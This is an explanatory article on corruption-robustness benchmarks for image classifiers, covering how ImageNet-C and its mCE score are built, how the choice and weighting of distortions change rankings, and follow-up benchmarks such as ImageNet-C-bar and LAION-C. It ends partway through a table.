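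In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained a network on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and tested it on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount. The two look much alike to people, but the network did no better than guessing among the 16 classes. Testing on one kind of noise can therefore miss a complete failure on another.

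### How Hendrycks and Dietterich built the benchmark

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a fixed test so that researchers could not report only the distortions their own method handled well. It applied fifteen distortions, at five severity levels each, to the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, producing 75 distorted versions of each photograph, or 3.75 million images in total.

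| Group | Distortions | Causes they give |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | dim light; the random arrival of light particles; bit errors |
| Blur | defocus, glass, motion, zoom | a lens out of focus; a frosted window; a fast-moving camera; a camera rushing towards an object |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | snowfall; ice on a lens or window; fog; changing daylight |
| Digital | contrast, elastic warping, pixelation, JPEG | lighting and object colour; stretched or squeezed small regions; enlarging a small image; file compression |

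Some distortions are partly random, so each foggy image has its own fog. The stored images are lightly compressed JPEG files, so images with added noise also have slight compression damage. The benchmark's instructions, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, still strongly recommend using the stored files so that everyone tests on identical images.

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the fifteen distortions, because a network that had learned them would look more robust than it is. They provide four other distortions for tuning a method before the final test: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, changes in colour saturation, and spatter, which imitates rain or mud on the lens.

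### How the noises and blurs work

The settings below come from the software package YAMLE, which contains an adapted version of the benchmark's code. The code rescales pixel values to between 0 (black) and 1 (white).

For Gaussian noise, the software computes

*x*′ = *x* + *c* × *z*

for each colour value *x* and cuts off any result below 0 or above 1. Here *z* is a fresh random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The strength *c* is 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 or 0.38, depending on the severity level. At level 5, a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 with *z* = 1 becomes 0.88, so on the usual scale it goes from 128 to 224. About a third of all pixels receive a larger push than this, upwards or downwards.

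Shot noise imitates a camera that catches very few light particles. For a pixel of brightness *x*, on a scale from 0 to 1, the software draws a random count whose average is *c* × *x*, then divides it by *c*. At level 5, *c* is only 3, so a mid-grey pixel catches 1.5 particles on average. Its new value can only be 0, 85, 170 or 255, and 22% of the time it is 0 (black). Black pixels catch no particles and stay black, whereas Gaussian noise speckles them too.

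Impulse noise replaces 3% of the colour values with 0 or 255 at level 1 and 27% at level 5, and leaves the rest unchanged. It treats red, green and blue separately, so the specks are coloured.

Defocus blur replaces each pixel by the average over a disc of radius *r* around it:

*x*′(*i*, *j*) = (1/*N*) × the sum of *x*(*i* + *a*, *j* + *b*) over all whole numbers *a* and *b* with *a*² + *b*² ≤ *r*²

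*N* is the number of pixels in the disc. The radius grows from 3 pixels at level 1 to 10 at level 5, and *N* grows from 29 to 317. At level 1, a single white pixel on a black background becomes a faint disc of 29 pixels, each with a value of about 9. The code also softens the edge of the disc slightly. The largest block in VeriVis holds 100 pixels, slightly fewer than the disc at level 3.

The other three blurs mix pixels differently:

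- Motion blur averages along a line at a random angle, so edges that run along the line stay fairly sharp.
- Zoom blur averages the photograph with enlarged copies of itself, up to 10% larger at level 1 and 30% at level 5. The centre changes little, while the edges of the picture streak outwards.
- Glass blur swaps pixels with random neighbours, at most 1 pixel away at level 1 and 4 at level 5, and smooths the image before and after.

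### Computing the score

Some distortions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare every classifier with AlexNet, a network from 2012. The corruption error (CE) for a distortion is

CE = (sum of the classifier's error rates at levels 1 to 5) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at levels 1 to 5).

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the fifteen CEs, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better.

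A classifier can get a low mCE simply by being accurate on clean images. To measure how much accuracy it loses on distorted images, Hendrycks and Dietterich also compute a relative CE, which subtracts each network's clean error from its error at each severity level before dividing. The average of the fifteen results is the relative mCE.

Under Gaussian noise, AlexNet's error averages 88.6% over the five levels. ResNet-50 has a CE of 80%, so its average error is about 70.9%.

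| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 / AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on clean images | 43.5% | 23.9% | |
| Error under Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 70.9% | 80% (CE) |
| Increase, in percentage points | 45.1 | 47.0 | 104% (relative CE) |

ResNet-50 gets fewer noisy images wrong than AlexNet, but its error rises slightly more.

The same pattern holds over all fifteen distortions. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 and a relative mCE of 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness itself had barely changed between the two networks, and that ResNet-50 does better on distorted images mainly because it is more accurate to begin with.

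This conclusion depends on counting lost percentage points. AlexNet is right on only 56.5% of clean images, so it cannot lose more than 56.5 points, while ResNet-50 could lose 76.1. Another measure is the share of its clean accuracy that each network keeps. Multiplying the published CEs by AlexNet's errors gives average accuracies on distorted images of about 39% for ResNet-50 and 21% for AlexNet. ResNet-50 keeps about half of its clean accuracy and AlexNet a little over a third, which looks like a real improvement. Some other networks in the same paper improved on the relative score, including ResNeXt-101, a larger successor to ResNet-50, which has a relative mCE of 80.1.

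The calculation also shows how easy the mCE is to misread. ResNet-50 gets about 61% of the distorted images wrong, not 76.7%.

### ImageNet-P and changing answers

Hendrycks and Dietterich published a second benchmark, ImageNet-P, which covers ten kinds of very small change, including translation, rotation, scaling and tilting. Each test item is a sequence of more than 30 frames made from one photograph. In the translation sequences, the picture slides sideways by one pixel per frame.

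The score, called the flip probability, is the share of pairs of neighbouring frames in which the classifier gives the two frames different top labels. For noise, each frame is compared with the clean first frame instead, since noisy frames do not follow on from each other. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, has a flip probability of 15.6% when the picture gradually changes size. That is almost five label changes for the same object in a sequence of 31 frames.

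Flip probability is a form of prediction-preservation, so it doesn't measure whether the answers are right. It also ranks networks differently from ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide each network's flip probabilities by AlexNet's and average the results. VGG-19 scores 66.9 and ResNet-18 scores 72.8, so VGG-19 is steadier, although ResNet-18 has the better mCE.

### VGG-19 and ResNet-18, distortion by distortion

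The CEs of these two networks show how much their average depends on which distortions are included. Hendrycks and Dietterich calculate a CE by dividing a network's average error by AlexNet's, which is in the second column.

| Distortion | AlexNet's error | VGG-19 CE | ResNet-18 CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 89 | 87 |
| Shot noise | 89.4% | 91 | 88 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3% | 95 | 91 |
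| Defocus blur | 82.0% | 89 | 84 |
| Glass blur | 82.6% | 98 | 91 |
| Motion blur | 78.6% | 90 | 87 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8% | 90 | 89 |
| Snow | 86.7% | 89 | 86 |
| Frost | 82.7% | 86 | 84 |
| Fog | 81.9% | 75 | 78 |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 68 | 69 |
| Contrast | 85.3% | 80 | 78 |
| Elastic warping | 64.6% | 97 | 90 |
| Pixelation | 71.8% | 102 | 80 |
| JPEG | 60.7% | 94 | 85 |
| **Mean (mCE)** | | **88.9** | **84.7** |

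ResNet-18 does better than VGG-19 overall and on thirteen of the fifteen distortions, but VGG-19 does better on fog and brightness. VGG-19 is also more accurate on clean images, with an error of 27.6% against 30.2%. Averaged over the four weather distortions, the two are nearly equal, with VGG-19 at 79.5 and ResNet-18 at 79.3. About a third of ResNet-18's overall lead comes from pixelation, where VGG-19 does worse than even AlexNet. An engineer choosing a network for a car that drives in fog and bright light, with a camera that never produces pixelated images, could reasonably prefer VGG-19.

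Whether a remedy appears to work can also depend on the list of distortions. Hendrycks and Dietterich ran a noise-removal program on the images before ResNet-50 classified them. It helped with noisy images but smoothed fine detail out of images without noise, and the mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1. On a benchmark with only noise, the program would have looked like an improvement.

### Weighting distortions by how often they occur

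Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average in which each distortion counts according to its frequency in the real world. If P(*c*) is the frequency of distortion *c*, this is

the sum over all *c* of P(*c*) × (the probability that the classifier is right on an image distorted by *c*).

The benchmark score gives equal weight to each of the fifteen corruption errors (CEs), regardless of how often each distortion occurs. Frosted glass therefore counts as much as a change in daylight, although it is presumably less common.

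Dividing by AlexNet's errors also weights the distortions unequally. One extra percentage point of error under brightness raises the CE for brightness by 1.8 points, because AlexNet's error there is 56.5%, while an extra point under impulse noise raises the CE for impulse noise by 1.1 points. Seven of the fifteen distortions are noises or blurs, and according to *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021), the average reflects robustness to blur more than robustness to brightness.

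An invented example shows how frequencies can reverse a ranking. Suppose two systems have these error rates:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 30% | 15% |
| Motion blur | 20% | 25% |
| Noise | 10% | 35% |
| Equal weights | 20% | 25% |
| Harbour (70% fog, 20% blur, 10% noise) | 26% | 19% |
| Underground car park (no fog, 30% blur, 70% noise) | 13% | 32% |

With equal weights, A is better. In the harbour, where most of the distorted images are foggy, A's error is 0.7 × 30 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 10 = 26%, and B is better.

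Real rankings may be harder to reverse. For VGG-19 to beat ResNet-18, fog and brightness would together have to carry about 73% of the weight, with the other thirteen distortions sharing the rest equally. Networks with closer scores would change places more easily.

The frequencies are hard to find. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) divides the possible inputs into small cells. It estimates how robust the classifier is in each cell and how often inputs from that cell will occur in use, then combines the two into a probability of misclassification per input. This probability is much closer to reliability than an mCE is, but the paper demonstrates the method only on simplified cases. An engineer would also need separate frequencies for each place of use. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness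 of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system for the Arctic, where heavy snow should count for more.

### ImageNet-C's list beside VeriVis's

Only blur, brightness and contrast appear in both ImageNet-C and VeriVis. ImageNet-C lacks occlusion (a mask over part of the picture), mirroring, erosion and dilation, and it has no separate rotation or translation. VeriVis has no noise, snow, frost or compression. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) notes that ImageNet-C lacks occlusion, translation and rotation, and introduces another benchmark for that reason. Because ImageNet-C doesn't test occlusion, a classifier could have an excellent mCE and still fail whenever a lamp post hides half of a pedestrian.

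Two of the fifteen distortions partly fill the gaps: snow, whose flakes hide small parts of the picture, and elastic warping, which begins by slanting and shifting the whole image at random. In YAMLE's code, this first step can move its reference points by up to 45 pixels at level 2, but by less than 5 at levels 3 to 5, where finer local warping replaces it. Raising the level therefore partly changes the kind of distortion.

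Even the distortions that VeriVis and ImageNet-C share are applied differently. VeriVis darkens and brightens images by up to 100 grey values, whereas ImageNet-C only brightens them, by 26 to 128. None of ImageNet-C's fifteen distortions simply darkens the image, so a good brightness score is no evidence of how well a model would handle driving at dusk. To change contrast, VeriVis multiplies pixel values by a factor between 0.5 and 2. ImageNet-C only lowers contrast, shrinking each pixel's difference from the image's average to 40% of its original size at level 1 and 5% at level 5.

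### Severity levels

Hendrycks and Dietterich chose five fixed settings for each distortion and described the results as ranging from "negligible to pulverizing". Shen and colleagues checked this range for nine of the distortions. They used a scale of visual change from 0 to 1, where 1 means no visual information is left. They divided the scale into 40 steps and counted a step as covered if it contained at least 20 images. ImageNet-C covered 59% of the scale for brightness and 33% for motion blur and glass blur.

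With Gaussian noise, ImageNet-C has almost no images below 0.5 on the scale, so even level 1 is rarely a mild change. Shen and colleagues made test images with random noise strengths and averaged accuracy evenly over the whole scale. Two networks that had almost tied on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise now differed clearly, and the order of another pair reversed. A buyer whose cameras produce mostly light noise could therefore choose the wrong network by relying on ImageNet-C. The new average is weighted arbitrarily too, since real noise is not spread evenly over the scale. The scale also cannot measure geometric deformation.

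The levels are also not comparable between distortions. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) designed six new sensor faults and tried to match them to ImageNet-C's levels before testing any model. One measure it used was the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which falls as the average squared change in the pixels rises. The target was about 25 decibels at level 1, a typical change of 14 grey values, and 12 to 14 decibels at level 5, a typical change of 51 to 64. But level 5 of the new faults was often harsher than level 5 of the existing distortions. Reporting that a model passed at level 3 therefore means little without the name of the distortion and its actual setting.

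### When the distortion destroys the label

A distortion is supposed to leave what the image shows unchanged. If fog completely hides a dog, the file is still labeled "dog", but nothing in the picture supports that label. The benchmark then marks a classifier wrong for answering "fog" or "unknown", although it has described the image correctly.

It is unclear how often this happens in ImageNet-C. For Gaussian noise, level 5 has a standard deviation of 97 grey values, only a little above the 90 at which Dodge and Karam considered objects easy to recognise. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust a network's internal representation of an image, leaves out level 5 because it alters the images too drastically.

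Lost labels add errors and also make classifiers look more alike. In another invented example, a classifier has errors of 20, 30, 40 and 50% at the first four levels, and AlexNet has 50, 60, 70 and 80%. Over these levels the CE is 140/260, or 54%. If level 5 destroys every label, both networks have an error of 100% there, and the CE rises to 240/360, or 67%. The same classifier then appears to be less of an improvement on AlexNet.

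One possible upper limit, used by Hu and colleagues, is the point where human performance drops. Shen and colleagues tested 7,718 people on fourteen distortions and found that accuracy fell slowly at first, then much faster beyond a turning point. For Gaussian noise, the three best networks were more accurate than people above a visual change of 0.85, so those images still contained information that people who saw them for a fifth of a second couldn't use. A limit based on people is a sensible minimum for a safety requirement, but it does not mark the point where the image no longer contains enough information to identify the label.

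Beyond that point, the safest response is for the system to report that it cannot see. Vasiljevic and colleagues found that VGG-16 spread its confidence over many more classes as blur increased, which offers some basis for such a report. But ImageNet-C scores only the top answer. A wrong label counts the same at 5% confidence as at 95%, so mCE does not measure whether a system can detect degradation.

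### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Better training alone greatly reduced ResNet-50's mCE. The leaderboard that Ecosyste.ms reproduces lists an mCE of 53.6 for a version trained on heavily altered photographs. Its clean error is 24.2%, slightly higher than the original's 23.9%, so the gain did not come from higher clean accuracy.

Much larger models have since gone further. *DINOv3* (2025) compares several of them by training a simple classifier on top of each network while leaving the network itself unchanged:

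| Model | Accuracy on clean images | ImageNet-C score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 19.6 |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 24.1 |
| AM-RADIOv2.5 | 88.0% | 27.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 30.0 |

SigLIP 2 is slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on clean images but has a much worse ImageNet-C score, so clean accuracy alone no longer predicts the ImageNet-C ranking. These models take larger images than the 224-pixel inputs used for the ResNet-50 leaderboard, and many large models were trained on web photographs that may already include similar distortions.

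Averages over the five levels can also hide low accuracy at the highest ones. In *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (2026), OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, a large model trained on captioned images, correctly classifies 54.8% of the images at level 4. At level 5 it classifies fewer than half correctly. The paper reports a mean of 42.1% for that level, although the fifteen figures beside it average 44.2%.

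Researchers still use ImageNet-C, but increasingly alongside other sets of distortions. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) combines it with a set of ten newer distortions and another of twelve that take the scene's three-dimensional layout into account. The name "mCE" now also refers to different calculations. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) keeps the formula but uses another reference model and 49 distortions. *ODF-Net* (2026) defines mCE as the average error, without dividing by AlexNet's. By that definition, ResNet-50's original result on ImageNet-C would be about 61 instead of 76.7, and AlexNet's 79 instead of 100.

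## How the list of distortions changes the result

Three of ImageNet-C's fifteen distortions are kinds of noise and four are kinds of blur. If networks that handle one kind of noise well usually handle the others well, the benchmark counts the same ability three times. In 2021, one research group measured how much different distortions test the same ability. Another built a second list of distortions and checked whether methods that did well on ImageNet-C also did well on it.

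### Measuring overlap

In *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici say that two distortions overlap if networks robust to one tend to be robust to the other. They measure this by training one copy of a network on images with the first distortion, a second copy on images with the second distortion, and a third on clean images only. They then test all three copies on clean images and on images with each distortion.

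The robustness score R is a network's accuracy on distorted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones. Write R₂(1) for the robustness to distortion 2 of the network trained on distortion 1, and R₂(0) for that of the network trained on clean images. The overlap score is

O = max{0, ½ × [(R₂(1) − R₂(0)) / (R₂(2) − R₂(0)) + (R₁(2) − R₁(0)) / (R₁(1) − R₁(0))]}.

The first fraction is the gain in robustness to distortion 2 from training on distortion 1, divided by the gain from training on distortion 2 itself. The second fraction is the same with the distortions swapped. Two identical distortions score 1, and two distortions score 0 if training on either one doesn't improve robustness to the other.

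Here is an invented example:

| Network trained on | Robustness to noise | Robustness to blur |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Noise | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Blur | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Training on noise raises robustness to blur by 0.1, which is 1/3 of the 0.3 gain from training on blur itself. Training on blur raises robustness to noise by 0.1, which is 1/4 of the 0.4 gain from training on noise. The overlap is the average of these two fractions, about 0.29.

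The single number leaves out some information. If training on noise helps with blur but training on blur doesn't help with noise, the average looks like a weak benefit in both directions. The formula also turns negative values into 0, so a pair in which training on one distortion worsens performance on the other can score the same as an unrelated pair.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici computed the score for every pair of ImageNet-C distortions, using a tenth of ImageNet's classes and two network designs. They had to train thirty networks, which took two weeks on one graphics card. Both designs gave a similar pattern. The three noises overlapped strongly, and noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression also overlapped considerably.

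Noise adds false fine detail, while blur and pixelation remove real fine detail, so a network that relies more on large shapes should lose less accuracy under any of them. But robustness to one kind of noise doesn't always extend to another, as Geirhos and colleagues found with salt-and-pepper and uniform noise.

### What a list heavy in noise and blur rewards

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici then split ImageNet-C in two. One part contains the eight distortions with the most overlap, which are the noises, the blurs and pixelation, and the other part contains the remaining seven. They compared the standard ResNet-50 with four versions trained by methods meant to make it more robust:

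- Stylised training adds photographs repainted in the style of other pictures.
- AugMix blends several altered copies of each photograph.
- ANT adds noise from a generator that has learned to produce noise the network finds hard.
- DeepAugment passes photographs through an image-processing network and alters that network's internal values.

They also tested two masks that had no overlap with any of the fifteen distortions. The border mask is a plain frame 10 to 45 pixels wide around the image, covering 17% to 64% of a 224-pixel photograph. The obstruction mask is a plain square 50 to 120 pixels wide, covering 5% to 29%. The table gives corruption errors (CEs), so lower is better.

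| ResNet-50 version | Noise, blur, pixelation | Other seven | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| Stylised | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

All four methods helped more with noise, blur and pixelation than with the other seven distortions, and three of them made the network worse at handling masks. DeepAugment had the best score on both parts of ImageNet-C and the worst on both masks. An engineer who chose among these networks by mCE would pick DeepAugment, which is worse at classifying partly covered objects than the standard network.

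One possible explanation is that a mask hides large shapes but leaves the fine detail around it intact, so a network that has learned to ignore fine detail has less information to use. The experiment doesn't test this.

The choice of distortions also affects which method scores better. Over the fifteen in ImageNet-C, the table implies an average CE of about 64 for ANT and 66 for AugMix, so ANT leads. But AugMix is 8 points better on each mask. On these rounded figures, AugMix would lead if the list also included two border masks and two obstruction masks, in different sizes, and the scores on them were similar. Four masks would not be an unusual number, since ImageNet-C already has four blurs.

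Laugros, Caplier and Ospici call ImageNet-C unbalanced because it gives blur more weight than brightness, and they see no reason for this. But blur should count more when the camera is on a vibrating machine under constant lighting.

### Six groups of distortions

In a follow-up study the same year, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici used overlap to sort 40 candidate distortions into six groups. The correlation between robustness to two distortions was 0.67 if they were in the same group and 0.10 if they were in different groups. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in robustness to one distortion that robustness to the other accounts for, about 45% and 1%. Testing a model on one distortion therefore gives a fair indication of its robustness to the rest of that group, but almost none of its robustness to other groups.

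They then generated sets of 1,000 benchmarks, each a different list of distortions. For each benchmark, they checked how well classifiers' robustness to its distortions predicted their robustness on five test sets of natural images. Benchmarks that covered more groups were better predictors. The balance among the groups and the number of distortions also mattered.

Generating so many benchmarks makes it possible to compare types of list. The best of 1,000 lists might fit the five test sets by luck, but luck is a less likely explanation if lists that cover more groups do better as a whole.

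The standard benchmarks were still better predictors in some cases, notably for ImageNet-V2, a set of newer photographs that other researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Those photographs differ from the originals in ways largely unrelated to blur, noise or masks, so a broader list of distortions has no obvious advantage there.

### Training images that resemble the test

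Data augmentation adds altered copies of images to the training data. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on ImageNet-C's own distortions, but researchers follow this rule inconsistently. *Label Augmentation for Neural Networks Robustness* (2024) cites the rule but, for one of the methods it compares, keeps augmentations that overlap with ImageNet-C's distortions, such as brightness.

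Even when training leaves out the exact test distortions, it may include similar ones. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained several networks on small photographs from CIFAR-10 and tested them on motion blur, which was not used in training. Networks trained on shifted, sheared or rotated images made far fewer errors than one trained on clean images, while networks trained on colour changes did no better. The training method overlaid altered copies of a photograph, and several overlaid shifted copies look like motion blur.

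To measure this resemblance, Mintun and colleagues describe each alteration by its effect inside a trained network. The last hidden layer of the network turns an image *x* into a list of numbers, *g*(*x*). For an alteration *t*, they compute

*f*(*t*) = the average of *g*(*t*(*x*)) − *g*(*x*) over 100 images.

If two alterations have similar values of *f*, they change the network's internal summary of an image in similar ways. The minimal sample distance compares an augmentation method with a test distortion. It is the distance from the average *f* of 100 random examples of the distortion to the nearest *f* among 100,000 random examples of the augmentation. For example, if a distortion lay at 0 on a line and three augmentation examples lay at 1, 9 and 14, the minimal sample distance would be 1, although the average distance would be 8.

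They use the nearest example because a network needs very few similar images to learn to handle a distortion. In one experiment, they trained networks on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise and gradually reduced the share of noise. Errors on impulse noise stayed low until that share was almost zero.

The main experiment combined nine basic alterations, five geometric and four of colour, into 512 augmentation methods, one for each possible subset. For 12 of the 15 distortions, the rank correlation between minimal sample distance and error was above 0.6, meaning that the network tended to make fewer errors when the nearest training example was closer to the test distortion. Brightness was one of the exceptions, perhaps because its effect varies so much between photographs.

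### The same methods on a second list

If these gains come from resemblance, they should shrink on distortions that look different. Mintun and colleagues designed 30 new distortions and generated many possible benchmarks from them. They measured how much each distortion added, on average, to a benchmark's distance from ImageNet-C, and kept the ten that added the most. They chose the severity levels so that the new benchmark would be about as hard as ImageNet-C for a normally trained network. They settled on this procedure before looking at how any augmentation method performed.

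ImageNet-C-bar, originally written as ImageNet-C with a bar over the C, includes checkerboard patches, sparkles, wavy refraction and several unusual types of noise.

The table shows the average error of ResNet-50 after different kinds of training. AutoAugment combines geometric and colour changes chosen by an automatic search, and Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches. The last column shows the gain on ImageNet-C-bar divided by the gain on ImageNet-C, with both gains measured against normal training.

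| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 58.1% | 57.7% | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
| Stylised | 52.4% | 55.8% | 33% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |
| ANT | 48.8% | 53.9% | 41% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 58% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix are almost tied on ImageNet-C. On ImageNet-C-bar, every method loses at least a third of its improvement over normal training. AugMix keeps more than half of its improvement, while Patch Gaussian is the worst of the seven methods and barely better than normal training.

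The network with normal training does about equally well on both lists, which suggests that the new distortions are not simply harder. Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks whose robustness comes mainly from other sources, such as a different design or more training data. Three of them did better on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, and the other two did worse by at most 1.1 percentage points.

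ImageNet-C-bar is only one possible list of distortions. If it left out checkerboard and one of the noises, the error would be 57.3% for AutoAugment and 57.2% for Patch Gaussian, compared with 57.4% for normal training, so both methods would lose almost all of their gains. The omitted noise resembles impulse noise, although the distance measure places it far from ImageNet-C. Few cameras will produce images with sparkle or checkerboard distortions, so the results are better evidence of how well a method handles unfamiliar distortions than of how it would perform on a road.

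Mintun and colleagues compare a list of distortions to a small dataset. ImageNet-C has only fifteen distortions, so it makes sense to keep some distortions aside for a final test, as researchers normally do with data. The four extra distortions that Hendrycks and Dietterich provided for tuning are too similar to the fifteen for this purpose. Mintun and colleagues mention glare as a distortion that a self-driving system might fail on despite good benchmark scores.

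Resemblance might also explain a disagreement over whether synthetic tests predict robustness to natural changes in images. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) evaluated 204 models and found that robustness to synthetic changes often transferred little or not at all to natural ones. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021) reached a conflicting conclusion. Mintun and colleagues suggest that the synthetic images may have resembled the natural ones more closely in one study than in the other.

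*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) offers another explanation of why augmentation works. It finds that methods improve overall robustness if some of their altered images stay close to the original photograph. A style-changing method that produced no such images gave no gain. But stylised training helped in Mintun and colleagues' experiments, though only modestly on ImageNet-C-bar, so closeness to the original can't be the whole explanation either.

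### Training on the distortions met in use

Training on the test distortions is sound engineering if the same distortions will occur in use. A factory that knows its lamps grow dimmer with age should train its inspection software on dark images, then test it on dark images of new items. The score is good evidence of how the software will perform under dim lamps, but it should not be presented as a measure of general robustness.

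Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GWMDriveVLA*, measured how far such training carries over in models that plan a car's path from camera images. They trained a model to imitate recorded driving, using equal shares of clean, blurred and darkened images, and scored its plans from 0 to 100 based on collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. Compared with training on clean images alone, the mix cut the average drop in score under blur and darkness from 2.20 points to 0.38, without lowering the score on clean images.

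They then trained the models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards high-scoring plans. The table shows how many points each of the final models loses under five distortions:

| Test distortion | Imitation training on clean images | Imitation training with blur and darkness |
|---|---|---|
| Blur (used in training) | 4.42 | 1.40 |
| Darkness (used in training) | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Motion blur | 2.82 | 1.25 |
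| JPEG compression | 1.33 | 1.14 |
| Noise | 1.14 | 0.82 |

The training helped with motion blur almost as much as with ordinary blur, but did little for JPEG compression and noise. The average loss would fall by 62% on a benchmark made up of blur, motion blur and darkness, but by 21% on one with only JPEG compression and noise.

The reinforcement learning used only clean images and undid part of the earlier gain, raising the average loss under blur and darkness from 0.38 points to 0.84. A robustness test is therefore out of date once developers train the model further.

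The list of distortions also affects which driving model looks best. ReCogDrive-2B beats WAM-Flow by 2.2 points on darkened images but loses to it by 0.9 on blurred ones. Fu and colleagues ranked eleven models on clean images and again on images with snow, and 17 of the 55 pairs changed order (a Kendall correlation of 0.38).

A developer can also train the same model with and without the test distortions and publish both results. Efe and Temizel did this in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) for software that looks for missing or wrongly combined parts in a product. They tested it on a mix of unchanged images and images made darker or zoomed out. They measured the chance that a faulty product gets a higher anomaly score than a good one, so guessing gives 50%.

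| Model | Clean images | Mixed test |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with darkening and zoom | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| Trained without them | 93.2% | 92.5% |
| CSAD, an existing method | 97.7% | 68.1% |

The model trained without the test distortions loses only 0.7 points, about as little as the one trained with them, so its robustness can't come from training on those distortions. Efe and Temizel attribute it to how the model classifies images. Their model learns to tell normal images from images with artificial faults, whereas CSAD compares each product with normal images taken under one lighting setup and from one camera position, so a darker photograph can look faulty. Efe and Temizel make no claim about real changes in lighting or camera position.

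*MedMNIST-C* (2024), a benchmark of distorted medical images, similarly tests its augmentation method first on distortions of a different kind from those used in training, then on all the distortions. It acknowledges that the second result may look like an overestimate.

### Building and scoring lists since 2025

Some researchers now report results on both lists. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) test their classifiers on small-image versions of ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar. The noise augmentation in their comparison leaves out every type of noise used in the tests. Mintun and colleagues' experiments suggest that training on similar-looking noise could still raise the score.

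Another approach is to fit the list to the field of use. In *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025), a user describes the field in words, and a language model selects suitable distortions and settings from a fixed menu. This could help a hospital avoid testing its scanner software on irrelevant distortions such as snow. But the language model can't choose distortions outside the menu, and its selection can't replace records of how often each fault occurs.

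How results are combined can matter as much as the list. *RobustSpring* (2025), a benchmark for software that estimates motion and depth, compares rankings by average, by median and by the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares models in pairs. Suppose one model has errors of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 60% on five distortions, while another has 15% on each. The second model has the lower average error (15% against 20%), but the first has the lower median (10% against 15%). If the 60% error is for fog, a carmaker ranking by median could choose a model that fails in fog.

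Overlap also makes a benchmark easier to manipulate. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) measures a benchmark's resistance to manipulation by the smallest number of its datasets that a developer must train on to guarantee first place. The same idea applies to distortions. Suppose a model trails the leader by 2.5 points of mCE, which is 37.5 points summed over the fifteen distortions, and training on a distortion lowers its CE by 15. Without overlap, the developer would have to train on three distortions to take the lead. But if training on one noise also lowered the CEs of the other two noises by 12 each, the total gain would be 39 points, and training on that noise alone would be enough.

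Testing distortions one at a time leaves another gap, even with a longer list. *TESTNAV* (2026) points out that ImageNet-C can't capture interactions between distortions that occur together, and uses a limited number of tests to search for combinations that cause failures. Fifteen distortions at five levels each can be paired in 105 × 25 = 2,625 ways, without counting the order in which the software applies them.

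## Models trained on web images: LAION-C and VLM-RobustBench

Mintun and colleagues could compare training images with test distortions because they had chosen both. This comparison is much harder for models trained on pictures collected from the web. ImageNet has 1.3 million training photographs, few of them badly blurred or noisy. LAION-400M, an open web collection, has 400 million captioned pictures, including out-of-focus snapshots, foggy streets and files that websites have compressed repeatedly. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched this collection for the names of ImageNet-C's distortions and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage.

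A model trained on web images may do well on ImageNet-C because it copes with distortions in general, or because its training images included these particular ones. Li and colleagues built a new benchmark, LAION-C, from distortions they expected to be rare even on the web.

### Six artificial distortions

| Distortion | What the software does | Mildest and strongest settings |
|---|---|---|
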